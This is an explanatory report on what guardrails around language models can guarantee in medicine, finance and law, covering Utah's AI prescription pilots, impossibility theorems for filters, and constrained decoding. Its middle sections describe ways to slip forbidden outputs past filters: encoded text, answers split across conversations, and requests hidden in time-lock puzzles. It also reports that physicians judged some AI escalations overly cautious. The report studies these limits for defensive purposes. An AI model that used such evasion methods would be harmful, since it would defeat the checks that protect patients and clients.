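# What rule-based guardrails around language models can guarantee in healthcare, finance and law

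## The kinds of guardrail and the kinds of guarantee

A guardrail is software outside a language model that restricts, checks or blocks what the model produces or does. Hospitals, banks and law firms use guardrails because they want a program that can read and write free text but cannot accept everything it writes. Some guardrails make the model's answer follow a set format so that other software can process it. Others compare the finished answer with source documents or written rules, or control whether the model can take an action such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy.

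Utah has gone further than most places in letting language models take part in such actions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's system, live since January 2026, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The guarantees possible for such a system depend on its guardrails. They range from mathematical proof to a percentage on a test set, and one product often contains both.

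### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then turns the scores into a probability distribution. A sampling step picks one token from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. Two runs on the same prompt can pick different tokens at any point, and all the text that follows depends on the token picked. No step checks whether a sentence is true or a dose is permitted.

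Operators can reduce the variation by setting the temperature, a parameter that controls how much chance enters the choice of token, to zero. Answers can still vary, even though the program then always takes the most probable token. In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an open model received the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

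The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The answer a patient gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. Repeatability helps an auditor who has to reproduce an answer, but it doesn't make the answer right, and a repeatable system can give the same wrong dose every time.

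Professionals in medicine, finance and law owe a duty in each case, and a good average does not help the patient who gets the wrong dose. The American College of Physicians, objecting to the Utah pilot in a letter to the state's medical licensing board, argued that a single renewal may call for a fresh look at symptoms, laboratory results and drug interactions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern in engineering terms: a risk-averse company needs to know whether it can rule an action out, and it cannot learn that from how the system usually behaves. These professions must also explain decisions afterwards, and "the dose was above the limit for this kidney result" is an explanation that a reviewer can check. Finally, someone is liable when a decision causes harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*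 (2026) proposed that Doctronic delete a clause from its terms of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Utah Department of Commerce likewise left patients' legal remedies intact in its agreement with Legion. It is unclear how courts will divide the blame, and in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello observes that they have mostly not had to rule on it yet.

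### One request, from question to action

Consider an invented case with an invented drug, examplin. An assistant built on a language model renews prescriptions for people who already take it. For each request it emits a record for the pharmacy, with three fields (drug, daily dose, review date), and a message to the patient in ordinary prose. The limit is 2,000 mg a day, or 1,000 mg if the patient's kidney function is below a threshold. With *d* for the daily dose in milligrams, *k* for the patient's current kidney function and *T* for the threshold, the rule is:

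- if *k* ≥ *T*, then *d* ≤ 2,000
- if *k* < *T*, then *d* ≤ 1,000

A patient has taken 2,000 mg a day for years. Last month a blood test showed that her kidney function was below *T*. She writes that she has nearly run out and asks for the same dose, which is now twice her limit.

**Retrieval.** The system fetches her dispensing history, her laboratory results and the dosing sheet for examplin, and puts them into the model's prompt. Retrieval grounding means giving the model such documents and requiring it to base its answer on them. If last month's blood test is missing, every later stage uses the wrong *k*. Real records can lack such results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared a full health record with the pharmacy dispensing data available through Surescripts, a US prescription network. The dispensing data do not reliably include creatinine, the blood value laboratories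 use to estimate kidney function. Utah responded mainly by keeping drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring off Doctronic's list. The office later proposed requiring current laboratory values for the continued supply of three drugs that prevent blood clots and had remained on the list.

**Generation.** The developer can write the dose limit into the prompt, but *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that a prompt cannot ensure the behaviour it requests. The paper counts prompting and model training as guardrails, but this report does not, because neither is software outside the model. Constrained decoding does enforce a format, by removing at each step every token that would break it. If the schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values, requires a whole number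 in the dose field, "two tablets" can never appear there, but the number 2,000 still can.

An **output check** uses a validator, which is a program or model that accepts or rejects the finished output. A few lines of code can confirm that the review date is in the future. Checking that the message agrees with the record is harder, because the message might read "two tablets, morning and evening". Developers often give such checks to an LLM judge, a second language model used as a validator. The architecture in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses symbolic checks for constraints that a program can decide and a mixture of rules and learned models for free text. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that a stack of validators is only as dependable as the validators in it, many of which are learned models that make mistakes.

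In a **rule layer**, the system applies the dose limit itself. This is simple for the record, because *d* is already a number in a field. For the message, a fact extractor, usually another language model, must first convert the tablets into milligrams. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a layer of this type, described in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. Language models translate the text into logic, and a reasoning program then tests the result against the customer's rules. AWS warns that a verdict of "valid" covers only what the customer's variables capture. For example, a pupil's claim that a fake doctor's note excuses late homework may pass if no variable records whether the note is fake. Similarly, a set of examplin rules with no variable for kidney function would let 2,000 mg through. The product only reports its findings, so the customer's own code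 has to act on them.

**Action.** The last guardrail is a monitor, a program that sees each action before the system carries it out and can stop it. In the example, it checks the record before it is sent to the pharmacy. Hong and colleagues describe a simulated airline service without a monitor, where an agent can cancel a flight that the customer has already flown, because the rule against it exists only in the prompt. Utah's pilots have hard stops at this stage, some more difficult to implement than others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page mentions one against dispensing controlled substances, which a list of drug names can mostly enforce. Legion's system must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, which requires recognising them in what the patient writes. In the first phase of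 the Doctronic pilot, a licensed practitioner must also authorise every renewal.

### Three strengths of claim

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) asks anyone who vouches for a guardrail to separate what they have proved from what they have measured and what they only expect. Measured claims come in two strengths, depending on whether the evidence extends beyond the cases tested.

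A *proved guarantee* holds for every case that meets stated assumptions, because it follows logically from them. Suppose the only route to the pharmacy runs through code that refuses any *d* above the limit. Then no examplin record above 1,000 mg reaches the pharmacy for a patient whose *k* is below *T*. This holds even for patients nobody thought of when writing the tests, and however badly the language model behaves. The guarantee assumes that *k* is correct, the code does what its author intended and no second route exists. It covers the record but not the message.

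A *statistical bound* is a limit on an error rate that holds with a stated probability, if future cases resemble the sampled ones. If a pharmacist reads 300 randomly chosen messages and finds none that contradicts its record, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of messages contradict their records. Individual messages may still be wrong, and the claim no longer holds if the hospital changes the model or opens the service to a different group of patients.

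A *measured rate* is an error rate observed on one test set, and it does not guarantee anything about other cases. When Hong and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service, the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement fell from 52% to 20%. Stronger models have appeared since and may well do better, but a hospital cannot predict from a lower test rate what will happen with its own patients.

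Strong guarantees tend to be narrow. The dose check proves one property of one field, while an LLM judge can assess the whole message but guarantees nothing about it. Ramnauth and colleagues see this trade-off between coverage and enforcement across the field, and conclude that existing guardrails mostly reduce risk, by amounts that have to be measured. Rules may cover more than that suggests. In three benchmarks for agents with a fixed set of tasks, one of them medical, Hong and colleagues found that symbolic rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. But they chose benchmarks with requirements precise enough to verify, and 85% of the 80 benchmarks in their wider review had no such requirements.

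### Errors in both directions

A guardrail can pass something it should have blocked, which is a *false acceptance*, or block something it should have passed, a *false rejection*. The invented counts below are for 1,000 examplin renewals, 50 of them unsafe.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe renewals | 45 | 5 (false acceptances) | 50 |
| Safe renewals | 95 (false rejections) | 855 | 950 |
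| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of unsafe renewals that the guardrail blocks (45 of 50, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of blocked renewals that are unsafe (45 of 140, or 32%). Both definitions treat "unsafe" as the target, and a vendor who treats "safe" as the target will get different figures from the same table. The vendor could also correctly say that 99.4% of the renewals that pass are safe (855 of 860), even though the guardrail misses one in ten unsafe renewals. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a guardrail that blocked nothing would get 95% of cases right, while this one gets 90%.

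Precision also depends on how common the danger is. If only 50 renewals in 10,000 were unsafe and the guardrail performed as before, it would block the same 45 along with 995 safe ones, and precision would drop to about 4%. Staff who see 22 false alarms for every real one may stop reading the alarms closely.

A guard can avoid all false acceptances by blocking everything. Amer and colleagues would call such a guard *sound*, because it blocks every forbidden output. They prove that, for some rules that no algorithm can decide, no guard can avoid both false acceptances and false rejections if the model can produce any text. They also object to treating refusals as harmless. In medicine, a refusal can do harm if it keeps a patient from taking needed medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking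 their medication as prescribed.

The Doctronic pilot has produced real figures of this kind. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information for the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, though state officials welcomed the caution in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can tune the system to approve more, which would normally increase false acceptances too.

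These percentages give a rough estimate of recall if every recommendation that a physician did not endorse counts as a miss. Out of 100 requests, the system rightly escalated about 19 and missed about 6.5, for a recall of 75%. Fierce Healthcare adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI, so that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations. By that standard, the same software missed about two and had a recall of 90%. Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* briefing say the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, so there may be no firmer standard to measure against. All these figures are measured rates, and they can't be turned into statistical bounds because the two news reports give no case counts. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since commissioned an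 independent evaluation.

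## Deciding which rules a program can check exactly

A program can enforce some rules without ever accepting a violation or rejecting a compliant output, but no program can do this for other rules. Many professional duties cannot be placed in either group until someone defines which outputs violate them.

### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues treat a rule as the set of output texts it forbids. In their model, a guard is a program that reads the prompt and the finished output, then always either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A rule is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in a finite number of steps, whether the rule forbids it.

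Their theorem assumes that the language model can produce any finite text. An exact guard then exists if and only if the rule is decidable. One direction is easy, because an algorithm that decides the rule can serve as the guard. The other direction turns an exact guard into such an algorithm:

1. Take any text *w*.
2. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until one of them produces *w*. The search must end, because the model can produce every text.
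3. Give the guard that prompt together with *w*.
4. Read off the verdict. The guard is exact, so it blocks *w* only if *w* is forbidden.

The search would be too slow to be practical, but the theorem is only about whether an algorithm exists. If no algorithm exists, there is no exact guard either.

Every guard for an undecidable rule is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could list them and reverse the guard's verdict on each, which would produce an algorithm that decides the rule. That is impossible. A sound guard makes all its mistakes by blocking permitted texts. These limits still apply if the guard is a larger language model, because it is still a program.

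### Rules on either side of the line

A program can check exactly whether a text contains any phrase on a banned list by reading the text once from left to right. The list can include patterns, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. It can also account for a little context, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word comes right after it.

A rule against false statements of arithmetic is undecidable if it covers every statement about whole numbers that uses addition and multiplication. This follows from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which implies that no machine can list all the true statements of this kind. If the statements use only addition, an algorithm can decide whether each one is true. A program can also check whether the instalments in a bank's repayment schedule add up to the stated total, because this only requires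 calculating a finite sum.

Rules about what a program does when it runs are also undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, someone can write a second one that runs the first silently and deletes a patient's file if the first stops. A guard that could always tell from the code whether the second program will delete the file could also tell whether the first one stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared.

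A monitor's task is easier than a guard's because it checks actions as they come up instead of predicting them. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. When the rule is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor stops the program if the next action is on the list. A guard that reads code fails on the file-deleting program, but a monitor stops the program at the moment of deletion if the monitor can observe and block every action.

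The advantage disappears when the action is delivering a text and the harm lies in its meaning. In the examplin case, a monitor can check the dose field in the pharmacy record exactly, but for the message to the patient, it has to determine whether the meaning is harmful, just as a guard does.

### What the theorem does not show

Every deployed model stops at some maximum length, so it cannot produce every text and the theorem does not apply to it. Its forbidden outputs form a finite list, and a guard could in principle check each output against that list, though the list would be enormous. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable rule, no single algorithm can take any length limit and produce a correct checker for outputs up to that length. They add that a particular bounded system may still have an exact guard that needs little computation.

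A time limit has a similar effect for programs, and Pérez-Acle works out how long the check must take. If a program may run for at most *T* steps, a checker can run it in isolation for *T* steps and observe the result. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that used the whole time limit predicted its program's behavior correctly.

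Random programs were much easier to check than the hard cases, which an opponent had designed. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status could be settled, a test run of 128 steps caught every unsafe one. These rates do not apply to the code a bank's assistant would write, because the random programs do not resemble it.

The theorem also sets no minimum for a guard's average error, since the infinitely many mistakes may occur on texts that almost never come up. Some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks an output less than once in a thousand uses. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for every rule and every target error rate, although someone would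 have to classify the texts in the set. A vendor can therefore report a very low error rate without contradicting the theorem.

A low average can still go with large losses, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Let *α* be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, *σ* the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* the least that such an output costs. If no loss is negative, then

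expected loss per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

Suppose a bank's assistant handles a million requests a month. One in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, half of the fraudsters' attempts succeed, and each success costs at least $20,000. The expected loss is at least 0.0001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $1 per request, or $1 million a month. A test on ordinary traffic could easily miss the successful attacks, because they make up only 50 requests in a million. The inequality also holds for decidable rules if the guard is poor. But a developer can write a sound guard for a decidable rule without blocking anything permitted, and *σ* is then zero.

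### Other impossibility arguments

An exact check on an output's words can still miss information that the recipient knows how to decode. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern patterns in the text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. They begin with the undecidability of program behaviour, then give an argument that also covers outputs of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to move every letter three places along the alphabet, so that a patient named Smith becomes "Vplwk". If an encoded text counts as forbidden whenever the original is, and the guard cannot determine which codes the user can undo, then any text might be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so the guard has to forbid everything or nothing.

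The encoding argument is compatible with the finite list described above because, as Amer and colleagues point out, their rule is a fixed set of texts, while the argument's rule depends on what the recipient can decode. The argument holds only if the model reliably follows encoding instructions, which was doubtful in 2023 and is less so now. A hospital using a filter can therefore prove that no listed name appears in plain form, but not that no patient's name gets out.

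Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces requested in separate conversations. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough, because "yes" and "no" can encode any text one bit at a time. They recommend ordinary security measures such as access control. For example, a model that never receives other patients' records cannot leak them, even in encoded form.

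An exact filter may also exist but be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case using time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that can be created quickly but take a set amount of computing time to open. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A specially constructed model has time to open the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one, if these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. A related construction defeats output filters.

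Ball and colleagues prove that *some* models defeat every efficient filter, but they conclude more generally that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their result is a good reason not to rely on a small prompt filter in front of a powerful, untrusted model. It does not affect a check that reads a dose from a field and compares it with a limit, because a hidden message cannot change the comparison.

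*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a broader claim. When NIST, the US standards agency that employs Vassilev, announced the journal version in June 2026, it quoted Vassilev as saying that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt can get past them. The paper's proof, which adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, does not support that conclusion.

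In Vassilev's argument, the true statement that no checker can prove has the form "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt, meaning that no short program can generate *x*. A guard only has to determine whether *x* is forbidden, which doesn't require proving such a statement. For example, a rule that forbids every prompt containing the word "examplin" meets the paper's premises, because there are infinitely many such prompts and the rule is finite. A one-line text search enforces this rule without error, even though no checker can prove the length of the shortest program that generates each of those prompts.

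The proof also uses an algorithm that goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length. Running it requires a program that can identify the forbidden prompts, and that program would itself be an exact guard. The paper defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so a prompt that the policy doesn't block is not in the set.

Vassilev's second theorem, for models with a limited context window, has a further gap. If short programs can generate every forbidden prompt, the statement about *x* is false for all of those prompts. The paper counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never confirms the statement, but the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker cannot confirm.

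NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The long record of successful attacks justifies this advice for any guardrail that has to interpret language. But a vendor cannot use the proof to excuse a failed dose check.

### Sorting real requirements

A developer can start by asking what information a program would need to check a requirement correctly every time. For some requirements, the model's output is enough. Others also need trusted data, meaning records that must be accurate for the guarantee to hold. The table sorts twelve typical requirements, in simplified wording.

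| Checkable from | Requirement | What a program can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | A renewal record has a drug, a whole-number dose and a date (healthcare) | Test each field against the schema | Whether the values are right |
| Output alone | A message contains no telephone number or email address (healthcare) | Search for listed patterns | Numbers written as words or in code |
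| Output alone | An advertisement carries the prescribed risk warning (finance) | Compare the wording | Whether the rest undermines the warning |
| Output alone | A court filing stays within its word limit (law) | Count the words | Whether the filing covers what it should |
| Output and trusted data | The dose is within this patient's limit (healthcare) | Compare it with the laboratory result and dosing table | Whether the result is current |
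| Output and trusted data | A message names no other patient (healthcare) | Search for names in the patient register | Descriptions such as "the village's only midwife" |
| Output and trusted data | An order keeps one share below 10% of a portfolio (finance) | Recalculate from holdings and prices | Assets held elsewhere |
| Output and trusted data | A cited judgment exists (law) | Look it up in a case database | Gaps in the database |
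| Judgement | A message that suggests an emergency reaches a clinician (healthcare) | Search for listed symptoms | Everything patients say in other words |
| Judgement | A communication is fair and balanced (finance) | Check for required and banned statements | The overall impression |
| Judgement | Advice is suitable for the client (finance) | Compare risk ratings | Whether it serves this client's needs |
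| Judgement | A cited judgment supports the argument (law) | Confirm that the quoted words appear in it | What the court meant by them |

Small changes of wording can move a requirement from one group to another. A program can check exactly whether a citation appears in our database, but it can check whether the citation exists only as far as the database is complete. Listed patient identifiers fall into two groups because some, such as telephone numbers, follow patterns, while others, such as names, don't. A program can check the portfolio limit exactly if the order arrives as fields in a record. If the assistant describes the order in prose, a fact extractor has to find the numbers first and can get them wrong.

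Rules in the judgement group are hard to check for a different reason from the halting problem. The theorem starts from a fixed set of forbidden outputs, but nobody has specified which advertisements are unbalanced. A firm could specify this, for instance by requiring a sentence about risk after every sentence about returns. A program could check that rule exactly, but the rule would be the firm's own, and an advertisement could satisfy it and still mislead.

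### Open texture and the splitting of vague duties

Legislators have good reason to leave such sets unspecified. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observes that lawmakers cannot direct each person separately, so laws must mostly refer to general classes of people, acts and things. General words have clear and doubtful instances, and no drafter can foresee every case. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*.

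The standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a child's toy car is open to argument. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes how Hart used the rule to separate a core of clear applications from a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. The legal scholar Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought it impossible to say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone can determine which applications belong to the core.

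Hart's account suggests having a program handle the core and a person handle the penumbra. Fuller's truck example shows that the program can also go wrong in the core. For example, a rule might forbid renewing a prescription before the previous supply has run out, to prevent stockpiling. The wording clearly covers a patient whose tablets burned in a house fire, and a program that compares dates will refuse her. Even an exact check therefore needs a way for an authorised person to override it.

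One way to split a vague duty is to put a checkable set on each side of it. Let *S* be the set of suitable recommendations, which no program can identify. The firm's compliance staff write two further sets that a program can identify. *N* contains the recommendations that meet certain minimum conditions, for example that the product's risk rating does not exceed the client's recorded tolerance and that the client's profile is less than a year old. *A* contains a few standard recommendations that advisers have approved in advance, such as a cheaper version of a fund the client already holds. If the staff have done this well, everything in *A* is suitable and everything suitable is in *N*:

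*A* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *N*

The program then blocks whatever falls outside *N*, releases whatever falls inside *A* and sends the rest to an adviser. It can prove that it applied both tests correctly, but not that *A* and *N* are correctly related to *S*. Staff must still use professional judgement to decide that, though only once for each rule rather than once for each client.

Pérez-Acle gives this approach a formal basis for programs. A gatekeeper can work without classifying everything if it has a checkable list that contains all it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Utah's list of renewable drugs works in much the same way. The state accepts that a drug left off the list might have been safe to renew for many patients.

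The cases between *A* and *N* still need a standard. When a requirement depends on meaning, Amer and colleagues advise stating the tolerated error rate, the pattern of use and kind of attacker it applies to, and who reviews failures. For "fair and balanced", a firm might require that reviewers find at most one unbalanced message in 200 in a random sample of ordinary requests. It would set a separate target for messages that testers have tried to distort, and name the compliance officer who handles complaints.

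Drafters can also reword part of a duty so that a visible act shows it was met. Pérez-Acle recommends this form because a finite record can show whether a program did something, but not that it never will. For example, "Never recommend a product without considering the client's finances" could become "record the client's income and debts before making a recommendation". A monitor can enforce the second version exactly. But an assistant can fill in the record and then ignore it, so the firm still has to read a sample of the recommendations.

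## Constraining the form of the output while it is generated

A program can usually check exactly whether a finished text follows a rule about its form. Constrained decoding enforces such a rule while the model generates the text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer it under names such as "structured outputs". Open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar provide it for models that a hospital or bank runs itself.

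### From a schema to a mask

Suppose the schema for the examplin record requires a drug name, a daily dose of 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 mg, and a review date. In JSON, a common text format for named fields and their values, a valid record looks like this:

`{"drug": "examplin", "daily_dose_mg": 1000, "review_date": "2027-03-01"}`

Constrained decoding then works as follows:

1. Before generation, software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generate exactly the permitted texts. One rule defines a dose as `500`, `1000`, `1500` or `2000`. Another defines a record as an opening brace, the three fields in order and a closing brace.
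2. The software compiles the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text from left to right and moves between states. Its current state determines what may come next. If the schema allows lists inside lists to any depth, the automaton also needs a stack to keep track of the open brackets.
3. During generation, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
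4. The software builds a mask, which marks a token as permitted if the text so far plus that token can still grow into a complete valid text.
5. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and renormalizes, meaning that it scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1.
6. It picks a token, moves the automaton to its next state and returns to step 3. The mask permits the end marker only when the text is complete.

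If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ<sub>*w* ∈ *A*</sub> *p*(*w*) for *v* in *A*, and *q*(*v*) = 0 otherwise.

For example, the model might assign probabilities of 60% to "two", 30% to 2000 and 10% to 1000 at the start of the dose field. The mask removes "two", and renormalization raises 2000 to 75% and 1000 to 25%.

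Step 4 is hard because the model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. The grammar treats `2000` as one symbol, but the model may produce it as `20` and `00`, or produce a closing quotation mark, a colon and a space as a single token. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates the problem with a tiny language of two symbols. B is an *a* followed by *b*s, C is an *a* followed by *c*s, and the two must alternate, starting with B. The token "aba" completes a B and begins another symbol, which could be either a B or a C. Since a C has to come next, the software must permit "aba" but remove "b" at the following step.

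One tool works out in advance which symbols each token can complete or start, then looks this up during generation, which takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The paper describing it also reports errors in existing tools, some of which removed tokens that the grammar permits. A tool with this error still produces only valid text, but it may be unable to produce the right answer.

### The guarantee and its conditions

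Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a short proof that any output that reaches the end marker fits the grammar. The mask allows a token only if the resulting text can still be completed to fit the grammar, and it allows the end marker only when the text already fits. The proof uses no property of the language model, so the guarantee also holds with a weak model, a badly written prompt or a patient's message containing hidden instructions.

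Providers tend to advertise the guarantee without its conditions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) promises responses that "always match" the developer's schema. This is true only if generation reaches the end marker and the grammar permits exactly what the schema permits, and either condition can fail.

Services stop a model after a maximum number of tokens, even if the output is incomplete. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps opening braces. The mask permits each brace because some longer text could close them all, but the model reaches the limit before it does so. In one of the paper's tests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B had to turn 1,000 requests into function calls, which are instructions for other software, using at most 128 tokens for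 each. With ordinary masking, about 95% of the calls in JSON were valid.

A higher token limit may not help. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports that schema validity stayed well below 100% for existing methods in JSON tests with limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. The mask only blocks tokens that would break the required format and doesn't steer the model towards completing the output. The paper's method adds this steering, based on the distance to a complete output.

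Dang and colleagues solve the problem by working backwards from the end. Their software calculates whether each state of the automaton can still lead to a complete text in the tokens that remain, and it removes any token that would make a complete text unreachable. With this method, all outputs were valid, and generation took 10% longer than without constraints, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking. The method needs a finite automaton, so it cannot handle unlimited nesting, and a forced ending may cut off a free-text field in mid-sentence. As far as Dang and colleagues know, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service all use ordinary masking, so code that calls them has to check whether each output reached its end marker.

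Providers support only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. AWS's documentation of structured outputs lists fixed sets of values as supported, but not minimum or maximum values, limits on text length or schemas that refer to themselves. The only minimum lengths it supports for a list are zero and one, so a bank could not use the mask to require two approvers' names. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* also excludes limits on numbers and text length. If a developer writes "maximum: 2000" for the dose, the mask therefore won't block 20,000, but it will if the developer lists the four permitted doses instead.

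Providers also differ in how they handle an unsupported constraint. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's helper programs remove the constraint from the schema and add it to the field's description. The maximum dose then becomes a request to the model. Some of these programs later check the response against the original schema. dottxt, a vendor of structured-output software, reported in February 2026 that Google's Gemini silently ignored properties it did not support.

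**Translation errors.** A tool can accept a schema but drop some of its constraints when translating it into a grammar. *DConstrain* (2026), which presents a new schema compiler, examines 305 schemas that this compiler rejected. XGrammar accepted 298 of them in strict mode, and for 124 of those it allowed JSON that violated the original schema. One schema required a value to match exactly one of several types, including "integer" and "number". The value 0 matches both and is therefore invalid, but XGrammar accepted it. These schemas were unusually difficult, so the error rate for a three-field record is probably much lower. Running an ordinary schema validator on the finished output catches these violations as well as truncated text.

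### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking also affects which valid output the model produces. Suppose the example record has an extra outcome field with two permitted values, `refer` and `renew_reduced`. The model starts this field with the token `renew` with probability 0.9 and with `refer` with probability 0.1. After `renew`, it adds `_reduced` only 1% of the time and nearly always ends the field instead, which would leave a value that is not permitted. After `refer`, it always ends the field.

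Both first tokens can begin a valid text, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the software picks `renew`, the mask then forces `_reduced`. So 90% of records contain `renew_reduced`, which the unconstrained model would write in only 0.9% of cases.

Correct conditioning means taking the model's own distribution, discarding the invalid outputs and rescaling the rest:

P(`renew_reduced`, given a valid output) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%

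The other 92% should go to `refer`. At temperature zero, the software always picks `renew` first and so always ends up with `renew_reduced`, even though the complete output `refer` is eleven times as probable as `renew_reduced`.

Alpay and Senturk derive the general correction in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026). The future validity of a token *v*, written *h*(*v*), is the probability that the model, without a mask, completes a valid text after *v*. The correct probability of *v* is proportional to *p*(*v*) × *h*(*v*). In the example, *h* is 0.01 for `renew` and 1 for `refer`. Masking ignores *h*, so it gives the right probabilities only when *h* is the same for every permitted token.

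If a model already follows the schema nearly every time, *h* is close to 1 for all the tokens it is likely to choose, and masking changes little. The distortion can be large when the schema excludes what the model would have written without it. Even correct conditioning only restores the model's ranking of the valid outputs, and the top-ranked one may still be wrong.

### Methods for correcting the shift

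The simplest correction is to generate without a mask and try again until an output is valid. This method, called rejection sampling, gives exactly the right distribution. In the example, 10.9% of outputs are valid, so it takes about nine attempts on average, but a complicated schema can require far too many. Several papers from 2026 propose methods that need less computation.

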